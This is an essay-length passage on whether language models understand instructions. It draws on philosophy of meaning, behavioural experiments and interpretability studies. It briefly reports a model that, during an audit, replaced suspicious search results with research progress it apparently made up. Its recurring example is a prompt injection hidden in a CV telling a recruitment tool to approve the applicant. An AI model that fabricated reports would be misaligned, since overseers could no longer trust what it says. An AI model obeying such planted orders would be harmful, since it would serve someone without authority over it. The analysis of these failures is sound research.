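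In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, Durt thinks that models lack the situation in which people use words. He calls the text around a word its co-text, and uses "context" for the co-text plus everything else that affects the meaning. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on the context. Models work only with co-text, so Durt concludes that they do not understand meaning. He adds that co-text compensates for missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from people using language in real situations. Who gives an instruction is part of its context, and a role tag puts some of that information into the co-text.

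### Where a model's words might get their meaning

Several philosophers reply that words can have meaning for a model, or at least in its output, without sensory contact with the world. Millière and Buckner survey their answers. Mandelkern and Linzen start from Saul Kripke's observation that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Someone who has heard only that Feynman was a physicist still refers to him by using the name, because speakers have passed it on to one another since he was first given it. A model trained on those speakers' writing could inherit the reference in the same way.

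The main objection is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether models intend anything. Koch replies that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, citing children and people who repeat a name involuntarily. These replies are plausible for names, but understanding an instruction requires more than reference. A model could refer to a candidate by name without any idea of what approving the candidate would involve.

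Lederman and Mahowald compare models to other technologies for passing on human writing. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, although the copier understands nothing, and a model's output could get its meaning from its training text in a similar way. But models also seem to coin names. If a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and invents a name for one part, no earlier writer has used the name that way, so the model has no meaning to copy. Lederman and Mahowald answer that models may have intentions, if crediting them with intentions gives the most workable explanation of what they do. This can account for the new names, but it gives up the simple comparison with a copier.

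Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word's meaning comes from how its concept connects to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, because people know how it relates to energy, friction and impossibility. Text contains plenty of evidence about such connections, so a model could learn them by reading. This account fits the hidden line in the CV better than a theory of names does, because understanding "approve" largely means knowing what has to happen before an approval and what follows from one.

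Millière and Buckner think the most serious objection is that a model may only imitate these connections. Someone who calls Bob a bachelor and then denies that he is unmarried has made a mistake. A model that assigns "unmarried" a low probability after "bachelor" has departed from common usage, but it is less clear that it has broken a rule it was following. They also note that Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, wanted the network of concepts to connect sensory inputs to behaviour, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. The recruitment tool comes closer to this than a chatbot, since some of its output approves real applications.

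### Whether training can make an internal state about the world

Suppose a pattern of activity appears inside the recruitment tool whenever a CV describes nursing experience, and this pattern raises the score. The pattern might represent nursing, or only the words people use about nursing. Many philosophers think that what it represents depends on its function.

Their standard example is a frog with a nerve cell that fires in response to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cell represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. But if evolution kept the cell because it helped frogs catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and firing at a bee is a mistake. Training can play the same role for a language model as evolution did for the frog, by keeping the internal states that improve the model's performance.

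On this approach, next-token prediction looks like the wrong kind of training, according to Millière and Buckner, who credit the point to Butlin (2021). It keeps states that help to predict text, so the function of those states would be to track text rather than the world. Mollo and Millière (2025) reply that post-training can supply what is missing. When developers train a model on human preferences, they favour states that lead to accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is. For Mollo and Millière, representing the world depends on whether training selected states for that purpose, and a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

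A version of the frog's problem also applies here. Raters reward answers they believe are accurate, so training may select states for tracking what raters will accept rather than what is true. The two differ little for facts that are easy to check. But if raters often share a mistake, a model that repeats it may be doing what training selected it to do. The problem is smaller when a computer can check what is rewarded, such as whether a program passes its tests.

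If Mollo and Millière are right, an injected order can cause an error in the strict sense. Suppose post-training kept a particular state because it tracked who wrote each passage. If that state indicates the firm when the tool reads the candidate's line, the tool has misrepresented the line's author. If training never selected any state to track authorship, the tool has not made a mistake about the author, because nothing in it represents authorship.

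### Understanding as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and intentions if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict what it does. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can usually predict its moves better by asking what it is trying to achieve than by asking about its circuits. Havlík reports that Anders Søgaard draws on Dennett's criticism of Searle to argue that understanding language does not require consciousness.

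Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by performance alone. To understand a subject, a system must answer questions about it, including natural rephrasings, with a high average score (for example, 0.7 out of 1) and almost never give a ridiculous answer (for example, less than once in a thousand questions). They judged that the models of 2024 did not understand any sizeable subject by this standard.

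Their definition gives little assurance against attacks, because it depends on how often each question comes up. A system that gives a ridiculous answer to one question in ten thousand would meet it, but an attacker can look for that question and ask it every time.

Critics think this approach makes it too easy to attribute minds to things. Searle cites a computer scientist's remark that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and replies that any theory with this result is false. Titus points out that people credited the 1960s chatbot ELIZA with understanding, although few would do so today. A better objection, which Millière and Buckner take from Goldstein and Levinstein, is that models answer differently when the prompt changes, which makes it hard to credit them with stable beliefs. For example, the recruitment tool might reject a CV and then approve the same CV with one line added.

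But a reasonable interpretation of that behaviour is that the tool aims to follow instructions and took the line to be one. On Dennett's approach, a successful injection can therefore be evidence that the model understood the words. If a meaningless string of characters had the same effect, it would not be evidence of understanding, since no belief or intention would explain why it worked.

### What an instruction requires besides its words

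Understanding an instruction also involves the person who gives it. Paul Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker who means something intends to affect the listener, and intends this to happen partly because the listener recognises that intention. To understand "approve this application", a listener has to recognise that the speaker wants them to approve it.

The candidate who hides this order in a CV wants the tool to recognise that someone wants the application approved, but not who that someone is. A reader who fully understood the situation would see an applicant pretending to be the employer and would have a good reason to refuse, which understanding the sentence alone does not provide. In Bender and Koller's terms, the conventional meaning s is the same whether the firm or the candidate writes the line, and only the intention i differs.

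Speech-act theory adds the condition that a speaker must have the authority to give an order. J. L. Austin, who founded the theory, pointed out that people do things with words, such as naming ships and giving orders, and that these acts succeed only in the right circumstances. If someone on a desert island tells a companion to go and pick up wood, the companion can reply, "I don't take orders from you." The companion understands the sentence and knows who said it, but the speaker has no authority to give the order. The same words from a ship's captain to the crew would be an order.

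Standing also depends on what the speaker asks for. A candidate may reasonably ask the firm not to contact their current employer, and a good recruitment tool would respect that. But the candidate has no authority to approve their own application. A tool that ignored every request in a CV would resist the hidden line but also ignore the reasonable request.

A system can therefore understand an instruction without knowing whether the person who gave it had the authority to do so. A clerk on her first day might find a typed note in a file telling her to approve the application. She understands the note and fills in the form correctly, but she assumes that her manager wrote the note, when in fact the candidate did. Understanding the words would not have corrected her mistake. Even if she had known who wrote the note, she might have approved the application if nobody had told her that candidates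 cannot make that decision. Experiments are needed to establish how often models make either mistake.

A device can also respond only to people with the authority to instruct it, without understanding what any instruction means. Searle says that an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell in a purely metaphorical sense. That door opens for anyone who walks up. If it had a card reader, it would open only for staff, but it would still understand nothing.

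### What each view predicts under attack

These views have different consequences for how a model should behave when someone tries to trick it.

| View | Does it predict a difference under attack? |
|---|---|
| Searle | No. The room's answers match a native speaker's by assumption. |
| Harnad | Not directly. An ungrounded system should struggle to connect words with things it senses, but this does not settle whose orders it will follow. |
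| Bender and Koller | Yes, for a system trained only on text. It should fail when the right response depends on what the speaker is trying to do. |
| Titus | Yes, if the Statistical Hypothesis is right. Changing the wording of an attack should often change the result, even when the meaning stays the same. |
| Durt | Yes. A model should fail when nothing in the text indicates who is speaking. |
| Inherited reference and derived meaning | No. The words have the same meaning whether or not the model obeys them. |
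| Conceptual roles | Yes, about content. A model that has learned what "approve" involves should recognise the order in unfamiliar wording, whether or not it obeys. |
| Mollo and Millière | Yes, if training selected a state for tracking authorship. Some injections should succeed because that state is wrong, and correcting it should prevent them. |
| Dennett | Only once someone has chosen an interpretation. A system that aims to follow any instruction it reads should follow the candidate's. |
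| Grice | Yes. A model that is better at recognising speakers' intentions should have more reason to reject disguised orders, though it may not act on that reason. |
| Speech-act theory | Yes. A model that ignores standing should obey people without authority, however well it understands them. |

An example supports the entry for Searle, whose argument is the most famous case against machine understanding. Suppose the people outside the room pass in a job description and a CV containing the hidden order, all in Chinese. The room's answers are indistinguishable from those of a Chinese-speaking clerk, so the room will obey the order only if the clerk would obey it. The man's lack of understanding therefore makes no difference to how the room behaves.

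Searle's argument applies equally to a program that fails and to one that never does, so it gives no reason to expect any particular failure. Searle describes only ordinary questions about stories, and the room could respond differently from a Chinese speaker to a hostile message that the rule-writers had not expected. The cause would be a gap in the rules. Better rules would fix it, and the man would still understand no Chinese. The same reasoning applies to real models, which do not match people on every input.

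It is also possible that nobody could write such good rules without creating something that understands. That would link understanding to behaviour, but it contradicts Searle, who holds that perfect answers are possible without understanding. By his argument, we should therefore expect no difference under attack between a system that understands and one that doesn't.

The layout of his room is more useful for thinking about injection. The man's rules are in English and the messages are in Chinese, so a Chinese note telling him to unlock the door has no effect on him. A note in English might, if he mistook it for another page of the rules. A language model's connection strengths correspond to the man's rules, and an attacker's text does not change them. But this does not protect the firm's instruction to score each CV, because that instruction is not part of the rules. It comes into the room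 as another message in Chinese, along with the CV.

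## Behavioural tests of whether models follow what an instruction says

If a model has a functional understanding of an instruction, its behaviour should change when the instruction's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. Researchers have tested both predictions since 2021, mostly with harmless tasks unrelated to security.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, asked models to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. For example, "She managed twelve nurses" implies that she managed someone, but not that she was a nurse. They wrote more than 30 prompts for this task. Some asked the right question. Others asked a related but wrong question, such as whether the second sentence paraphrases the first, or a completely wrong one, such as whether the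 text is sports news. Others replaced the question with an irrelevant remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long, and the rest contained only the two sentences.

Most of the models learned the task from a small set of worked examples, usually between 4 and 256. They learned equally fast whether the prompt contained the right question or an irrelevant remark about soup stock, whereas someone who understands instructions should learn faster from the right question. This held for every model that learned from examples, up to the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Some of the wording did affect performance. Prompts with no added text worked much worse, and when the researchers swapped the answer words, so that "no" meant the second sentence followed from the first, one model's typical accuracy after 32 examples was 22 percentage points lower.

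The worked examples complicate the result because they reveal the task by themselves. A person who saw 32 sentence pairs with the right answers could also work out the task and ignore the irrelevant text about soup stock. But a person given the right question would hardly need the examples, and should have done much better at the start than someone given the soup stock text.

A test without examples avoids this problem. T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 78 per cent when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as it scored with one of the proper instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored about 53 per cent. T0++ apparently did the task the researchers had in mind instead of the one they asked for. Even so, it was the only model in the study whose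 average scores distinguished proper instructions from every other kind of prompt, and its developers had trained it on more tasks than its sister models. This suggests that training on instructions makes models more sensitive to the content of instructions.

### Negated instructions

A stricter test is to reverse the instruction. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) did this for nine standard tasks in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, so that "Complete the sentence with the appropriate ending" became a request for an inappropriate one. Larger models did better on the original instructions and worse on the reversed ones. The average of the two scores stayed near 50 per cent at every model size.

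That average is what we would expect from a model that ignores the reversal. With two endings to choose from, a model that picks the appropriate one 80 per cent of the time under either instruction scores 80 per cent on the original task and 20 per cent on the reverse. A better model might score 90 and 10. So the larger models did worse on the reversed tasks because they were getting better at the original ones, not because they were more confused about negation. Three 13-year-olds did some of the same tasks, and even with the best method for improving them, the models scored 31 points lower than the children. InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, did only slightly better than GPT-3.

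Newer models still have trouble with some negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any other city would be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent, and the six open models in 37 to 71 per cent. All the models repeated their original answer more often when it was also the reply they gave most often to negated questions of that kind. The open models also repeated it more often the more confident they had been.

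These questions are strange, though. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a helpful person might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Jang and colleagues had suggested that large models might similarly treat a rare negation as a grammatical mistake. The interpolation claim also predicts errors here, since such questions are rare in human writing.

Models do much better when a problem states what "not" means. If a firm's records show no nursing licence for an applicant, "not licensed" is true if the records are complete, but unknown if they may be incomplete. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which reading of negation to apply to a set of logical rules. Two frontier models got every problem in the main test right, while the strongest open model scored between 59 and 74 per cent. The best models can therefore apply an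 explicit rule about negation exactly, so a wrong "Madrid" from one of them is weak evidence that it doesn't understand "not" at all.

### An instruction against fifty contrary replies

An instruction can also conflict with what has already happened in a conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tested this by giving models conversations in which the assistant appears to have disobeyed the user. The user asks for a certain kind of answer to every question, such as the single word "USA". The researchers then insert up to 50 exchanges in which the user asks a factual question and the assistant replies "EU". The model did not write these replies, but they appear in the conversation as its own. Finally, the user asks one more question, which the model answers itself.

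The experiment tested 13 models. In five "fixed-output" conditions, the right answer was the same word or sentence every time. In eight "task" conditions, the model had to write something new for each question, such as a Russian translation after a series of French ones. Each model gave 420 answers per condition, spread evenly over twelve conversation lengths, from one planted reply to 50.

On average, the models followed the instruction 27 per cent of the time in the fixed-output conditions and 43 per cent in the tasks. The differences between models were very large.

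| Model | Fixed output | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

After 50 planted replies, Llama 3.3 still gave the instructed fixed answer 95 per cent of the time, while Qwen3 235B gave it half the time or less after just one. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why Llama did so well, but general ability does not seem to be the reason. In the fixed-output conditions, models' scores did not correlate significantly with their results on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, or on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. In the tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of statistical significance, and the correlation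 with GPQA was weaker.

Both models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning before answering scored much higher with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57 to 92 per cent on tasks. On fixed outputs it reached 64 per cent with reasoning, but the paper gives its score without reasoning as 10 per cent in one place and 17 in another. Hermes-4 rose from 4 to 60 per cent on tasks and from 2 to 68 per cent on fixed outputs.

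Training also affects whether a model follows the instruction. The researchers compared versions of one open model, OLMo 3.1, from successive stages of its post-training. After training on example answers alone, it followed the instruction in 4 per cent of task trials. Further training on preferences between pairs of answers raised that to 22 per cent, and a final stage of training on automatically checked answers brought no further gain. This fits the earlier account of post-training as a change in what the model is optimised for. After a long run of "EU", another "EU" is the most likely continuation, so a model has to learn to give the instruction more weight than the pattern.

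The difference between fixed outputs and tasks has at least two possible explanations. A translation requires the model to engage with the question, and it also produces a different reply each time. To test these explanations separately, Camassa and Shiller ran two follow-up conditions on three models. In the first, the model had to engage with each question, but its replies could vary little. It had to label the question "science" or "humanities" after planted replies that always said "economics". The second condition required varied replies that had nothing to do with the question. The model had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal after planted replies about geography, or the reverse.

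The three models scored 43 per cent in the labelling condition, close to their 39 per cent when told to answer "USA". They scored 57 and 69 per cent in the two random-fact conditions, at or above their average for the original tasks. The contrast was clearest in GPT-5.2, which scored 10 per cent for "USA", 17 for labelling, and 79 and 94 for random facts. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern because it already scored near 100 per cent on the single-word answers.

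Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output protects a model more than engagement with the question does. They argue that the network's copying mechanisms can easily repeat a one-word reply, whereas varied sentences contain no single string to copy. The evidence is suggestive but limited, since it comes from three models and one labelling task. The random facts were also longer than the labels, so length might explain part of the effect.

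### Whether following the pattern is a misunderstanding

A model that answers "EU" after being told to answer "USA" has not followed the instruction, but it might still have understood it. By that point, the user has asked up to 50 questions, received the wrong kind of answer every time, and never complained. A person joining the conversation then could reasonably conclude that the instruction had lapsed or that the user had meant something else.

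In one trial, the user asked Hermes-4 for Russian translations, but 43 planted replies were in French. In its written reasoning, the model noted both the request for Russian and the French replies, and concluded that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction. It then answered in French, even though it had not misread the word "Russian".

But this explanation does not cover all the results. The user's silence is equally good evidence that an instruction has lapsed whether the planted replies say "EU" or describe a mountain range. If models were drawing that inference, they should give up at about the same rate in both cases, but GPT-5.2 gave up in 90 per cent of the "USA" trials and at most 21 per cent of the random-fact trials. In another trial, Hermes-4 correctly reasoned that the earlier replies were wrong and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but then output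 "EU".

The researchers also tested the explanation more directly, by telling six models that the replies were planted. The user's message said that the user would hardcode some of the assistant's answers and stop at some point, and that the model should take care to give the instructed answer. In the "USA" condition, average instruction-following rose from 40 to 48 per cent. Five models improved, with Gemma-3 12B gaining the most, at 40 points, but Llama 3.3 fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Because there were few models and their results varied widely, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 41, which includes no change.

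Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because the warning repeats the instruction as well as explaining the planted replies, and a reminder alone might have helped. The remaining failures are more informative, because a reader who understood the warning would have had no reason to think that the instruction had lapsed. After the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the instructed answer only 46 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 11 per cent.

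Other results suggest that the models did process what the sentences said. When the instruction was to answer "I love being helpful" and the planted replies said "I hate being helpful", models followed the instruction 32 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when the two sentences were swapped. In the fixed-output conditions that involved values or facts, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 per cent of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6 per cent of those that conflicted with it. A mechanism that only copied the previous reply would not have produced these differences.

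The recruitment tool could have this problem without an attacker. Suppose the firm asks for scores out of 100, but because of an early fault the conversation already contains forty scores out of 10. The tool may well score the next CV out of 10, and a clearer instruction might not help, because the tool may already understand the original one.

### Harmless rewording

Several studies keep an instruction's meaning and change only its wording. Unlike persuasive wording, these changes add no reason to comply.

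Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for short answers of an exact length. The eleven models in the main analysis complied 49.5 per cent of the time with instructions like "Answer using exactly eight words". They complied only 28.9 per cent of the time with instructions like "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", which is more awkward but asks for the same thing. The researchers also had people read the instructions, and found that models could behave very differently even where the readers all agreed that an exact count was required.

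"Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" did as well as the plain version, so negative phrasing alone does not explain the effect. In a further comparison on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end cut compliance from 54.9 to 36.7 per cent. Zhan and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to a mixture of length, word order and phrasing. This is roughly what Titus's Statistical Hypothesis predicts, since behaviour changed while meaning did not. But even the plainest wording failed about half the time, so these models, some of which ran without reasoning, were already unreliable at producing an exact number of words. Awkward wording may have made a hard task harder, as it might for a person counting under time pressure.

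Strong models look steadier on easier instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 541 prompts containing checkable requirements, such as a minimum length. GPT-5 satisfied 95.9 per cent of the prompts. Its score fell to 90.4 per cent when it had to pass both the original prompt and three rephrasings to get credit, and to 78.4 per cent when it had to pass ten versions, some of which added a requirement or changed the original one.

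Dong and colleagues rightly treat these drops as a sign of unreliability, but the drops are not good evidence that rewording causes the failures. A model that failed 4.1 per cent of prompts at random would pass all four versions of a task only about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks, and it often passed or failed a task regardless of how the prompt was worded.

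Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt formats. Under a standard automatic scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, depending on the format. When another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The models had often given correct answers in a form that the automatic method did not recognise. Human judges mostly agreed with the judging model, although for 27 per cent of the questions they checked, the answer was right under some formats and wrong under others. This criticism does not apply to the word-count study, because counting is enough to check whether an answer has eight words.

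### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that asking people to explain an instruction is a good way to check whether they understand it, but that this may not work for models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables has a wrong interpretation, and will get haikus wrong in a predictable way. Because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can rule out every wrong interpretation a person is likely to have. A keystone is therefore a valid test for people, but a model might pass it with a wrong interpretation that no person would have. The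 paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Researchers asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. When asked whether examples were real instances of a concept, the models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. They failed 40 per cent of the time when writing an instance and 40 per cent when editing one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly said that the lines did not rhyme.

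The models were also inconsistent. Each one produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own output in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 0.03.

How much this shows depends on whether people who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can define iambic pentameter but cannot write a line of it. Mancoridis and colleagues do not report human scores on the same tasks, although they print failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter initial test, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples, which is a better reply to the objection that people also fail to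 use concepts they can define.

The failure rates come from models that are now old, and current ones may do far better. The argument about tests does not depend on those rates, because a recruitment tool's ability to define prompt injection perfectly does not show that it would notice an injection in a CV.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. Fluent speakers lose track of long sentences and say the wrong word when tired, but we don't conclude that they don't know the language. For a model given an instruction, competence is the ability to work out what the instruction requires, and performance is whether the model does what is required on a particular occasion.

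A model might fail for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Webson and Pavlick consider two such reasons for their own results. A person could understand an instruction perfectly and still do no better with it than without it, because the task was too hard or because they were ignoring the instruction. Webson and Pavlick doubt that their models were simply ignoring the prompts, since the models did much worse with empty prompts than with irrelevant ones. The planted-reply experiment adds a third possibility, that the model works out the right answer but a stronger habit determines its output.

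Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found evidence of such a habit inside six open models. Asked to complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", the models preferred the right answer only 45 to 58 per cent of the time, and "bird" was a typical mistake. Adding the negation shifted the models' preference in the right direction in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, but not always far enough. When the researchers switched off some connections in the later layers that had been promoting words that usually go with "fly", accuracy rose to between 64 and 69 per cent. So part of the failure was one of performance, but the models still got about a third of the answers wrong, and the experiment does not show that they had the competence to get those right.

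*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) makes a similar distinction for instructions not to do something. Models partly suppress the forbidden output even when they go on to produce it, which the paper treats as evidence that they comprehend the instruction.

Success is just as ambiguous. T0++ gave the right answers to a question that was not in its prompt. A GPT-3 model that chose the appropriate ending when told to would have chosen the same ending when told not to. In both cases the model seemed to follow the proper instruction, and only testing it with a second prompt that had a different meaning showed that the instruction had little effect on its score.

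The distinction between competence and performance can also be used to explain away any unwelcome result, since a failure can be blamed on performance and a success on a shortcut. To credit a model with competence it did not display, we need separate evidence that it has the ability. The effect of reasoning on GPT-5.2 is an example of such evidence. The model followed the instruction in 57 per cent of the planted-reply tasks without reasoning and in 92 per cent when it could reason first, so most of its earlier failures cannot have come from an inability to understand what the user wanted.

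A firm could use the same approach on its recruitment tool. Suppose the tool approved an applicant who had no nursing licence, against its instructions. The firm could give it the same CV in a fresh conversation, then repeat the test with the rule reversed and with the rule reworded. If reversing the rule changes the decision but rewording it does not, the tool probably understands the rule, and the firm should look for something in the original conversation that overrode it. If the tool approves the applicant every time, its decision does not depend on the rule, even if it can recite it.

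## What a model's internal states show about its grasp of a text

Researchers can change the recruitment tool's instructions and run it again. They can also look at the numbers the model computes as it reads, and alter them to see what changes.

### When an internal state represents something

An internal state represents a fact about a text only if it carries that information and the model uses it. Researchers usually test for the information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from the model's internal activity. For "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If it does so reliably on new sentences, the internal activity carries that information.

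Millière and Buckner point out that finding information in a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it. Researchers might be able to read the number of commas in a CV from the recruitment tool's internal activity even if commas never affect the score. To test whether a model uses the information, they have to alter the internal activity and see whether the model's behavior changes. When researchers in one study erased the information about singular and plural, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

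Many philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, as when the frog's nerve cell fires at a bee. An experiment can test part of this. If researchers alter the state so that it marks "keys" as singular, the model should write "is", the mistake a person would make if they thought the subject was singular. If it produced gibberish instead, the experiment would give no reason to think the state had represented anything. Mollo and Millière also require that training kept the state because it tracked whether subjects were singular or plural.

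### Reading the words a model is poised to say

A probe finds only the property it was built to find, but the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, doesn't need anyone to choose a property first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses the lens to list the words that a model is poised to output at any point in a text, whether or not it outputs them.

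To build the lens, they took a thousand short passages and calculated how a tiny change in the numbers at one layer would affect the numbers at the last layer, both for the same token and for every later one. Averaging these effects gives a single table for each layer, J. The lens then reads a state as follows:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of numbers for one token at the chosen layer, and J × h estimates what those numbers would contribute to the last layer. The norm step rescales the result. W is the table the model uses to turn its last-layer numbers into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because, in a single passage, a state might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that passage. If it does so on average over a thousand passages, it is more likely to carry the concept in a form the model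 could put into words.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears on the lens's list in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word on the list corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states. The researchers measured how far the state pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model then answered "6".

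They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random alternative of the same kind. The answer changed to match in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

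Functional understanding also has to hold across different wordings. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues represented each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's states over prompts that hinted at the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then split this average into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce, typically 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part for another concept's changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so in only 28 per cent. So most of what a probe could find in these states had comparatively little influence on the answer.

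### Swapping one country for another

If an internal state represents France, changing it should affect every answer that depends on France. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model for facts such as the country's capital, main language and continent, and made the same swap from "France" to "China" in its internal state each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across four countries and four kinds of question, such swaps produced the new country's answer in 42 of 48 trials.

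It worked much less well on months, animals and number words, where only 34 of 144 trials succeeded and none of the 48 with number words did. In most of the failures, the original concept had ranked low on the lens's list. The model may process small numbers differently, or its states for numbers may not correspond to the tokens for number words. The impressive result for countries does not generalise to everything a model reads about.

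Someone who accepts Titus's Statistical Hypothesis could reply that the swap only replaced one word with another, since "France" was in the prompt and "Beijing" often appears near "China". Another of the paper's experiments is harder to explain this way. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, but did not name it. The model then had to name either the country the sentence described or one it did not.

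If the state for "France" only made the word "France" more likely, removing it should make that answer rarer under both instructions. That happened when the researchers removed it from the later layers. When they removed it from earlier layers, the model could still name France, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. The early state apparently helped the model work out what not to say. The instruction therefore determined how the model used the concept, which a simple association between words would not explain.

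### Making a state false

To see what happens when a state is wrong about the text, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and changed its internal state from "Spanish" to "French" as it read the question. When they asked what language a passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and for the word for "hello" it gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola". These answers would all have been right for a French passage, so the model's mistakes matched the content of the false state.

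The same swap had no effect on some other tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. It must therefore have represented the language in another form that the swap did not change. Showing that a state guides one task does not show that it guides every task that depends on the same fact.

### What suppression removes and what it spares

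Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed many of these states at once. For each token, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model also became much worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets.

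Other abilities barely changed. The model could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find an answer in a passage, classify a text's sentiment and judge whether a sentence was acceptable English. A model can therefore score almost the same on some standard tests of language understanding with or without these states. A recruitment tool with the states suppressed might still find the date on a nursing licence but fail to work out that the licence has expired.

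Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers suggest that written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 followed instructions more often in the planted-reply experiment when it could reason first.

### The search results a model flagged as an injection

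Some words on the lens's list are assessments of a text. In one example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says that the pain has gone. While the assistant is still reading the message, its list contains "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg, but "unsafe" and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. In the corresponding base model, the list contains words such as "pain" for both doses. The assistant's state therefore reflects what the number implies for the user, and post-training seems to have produced this early assessment.

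An assessment of this kind also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read suspicious search results during an audit. An automated auditor told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model chose recent research on the inner workings of AI models. The auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded the team doing this work and released unsafe models. At one point in those results, words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" dominated the lens's list. In its reply, the model left out the results and described research progress it had made up.

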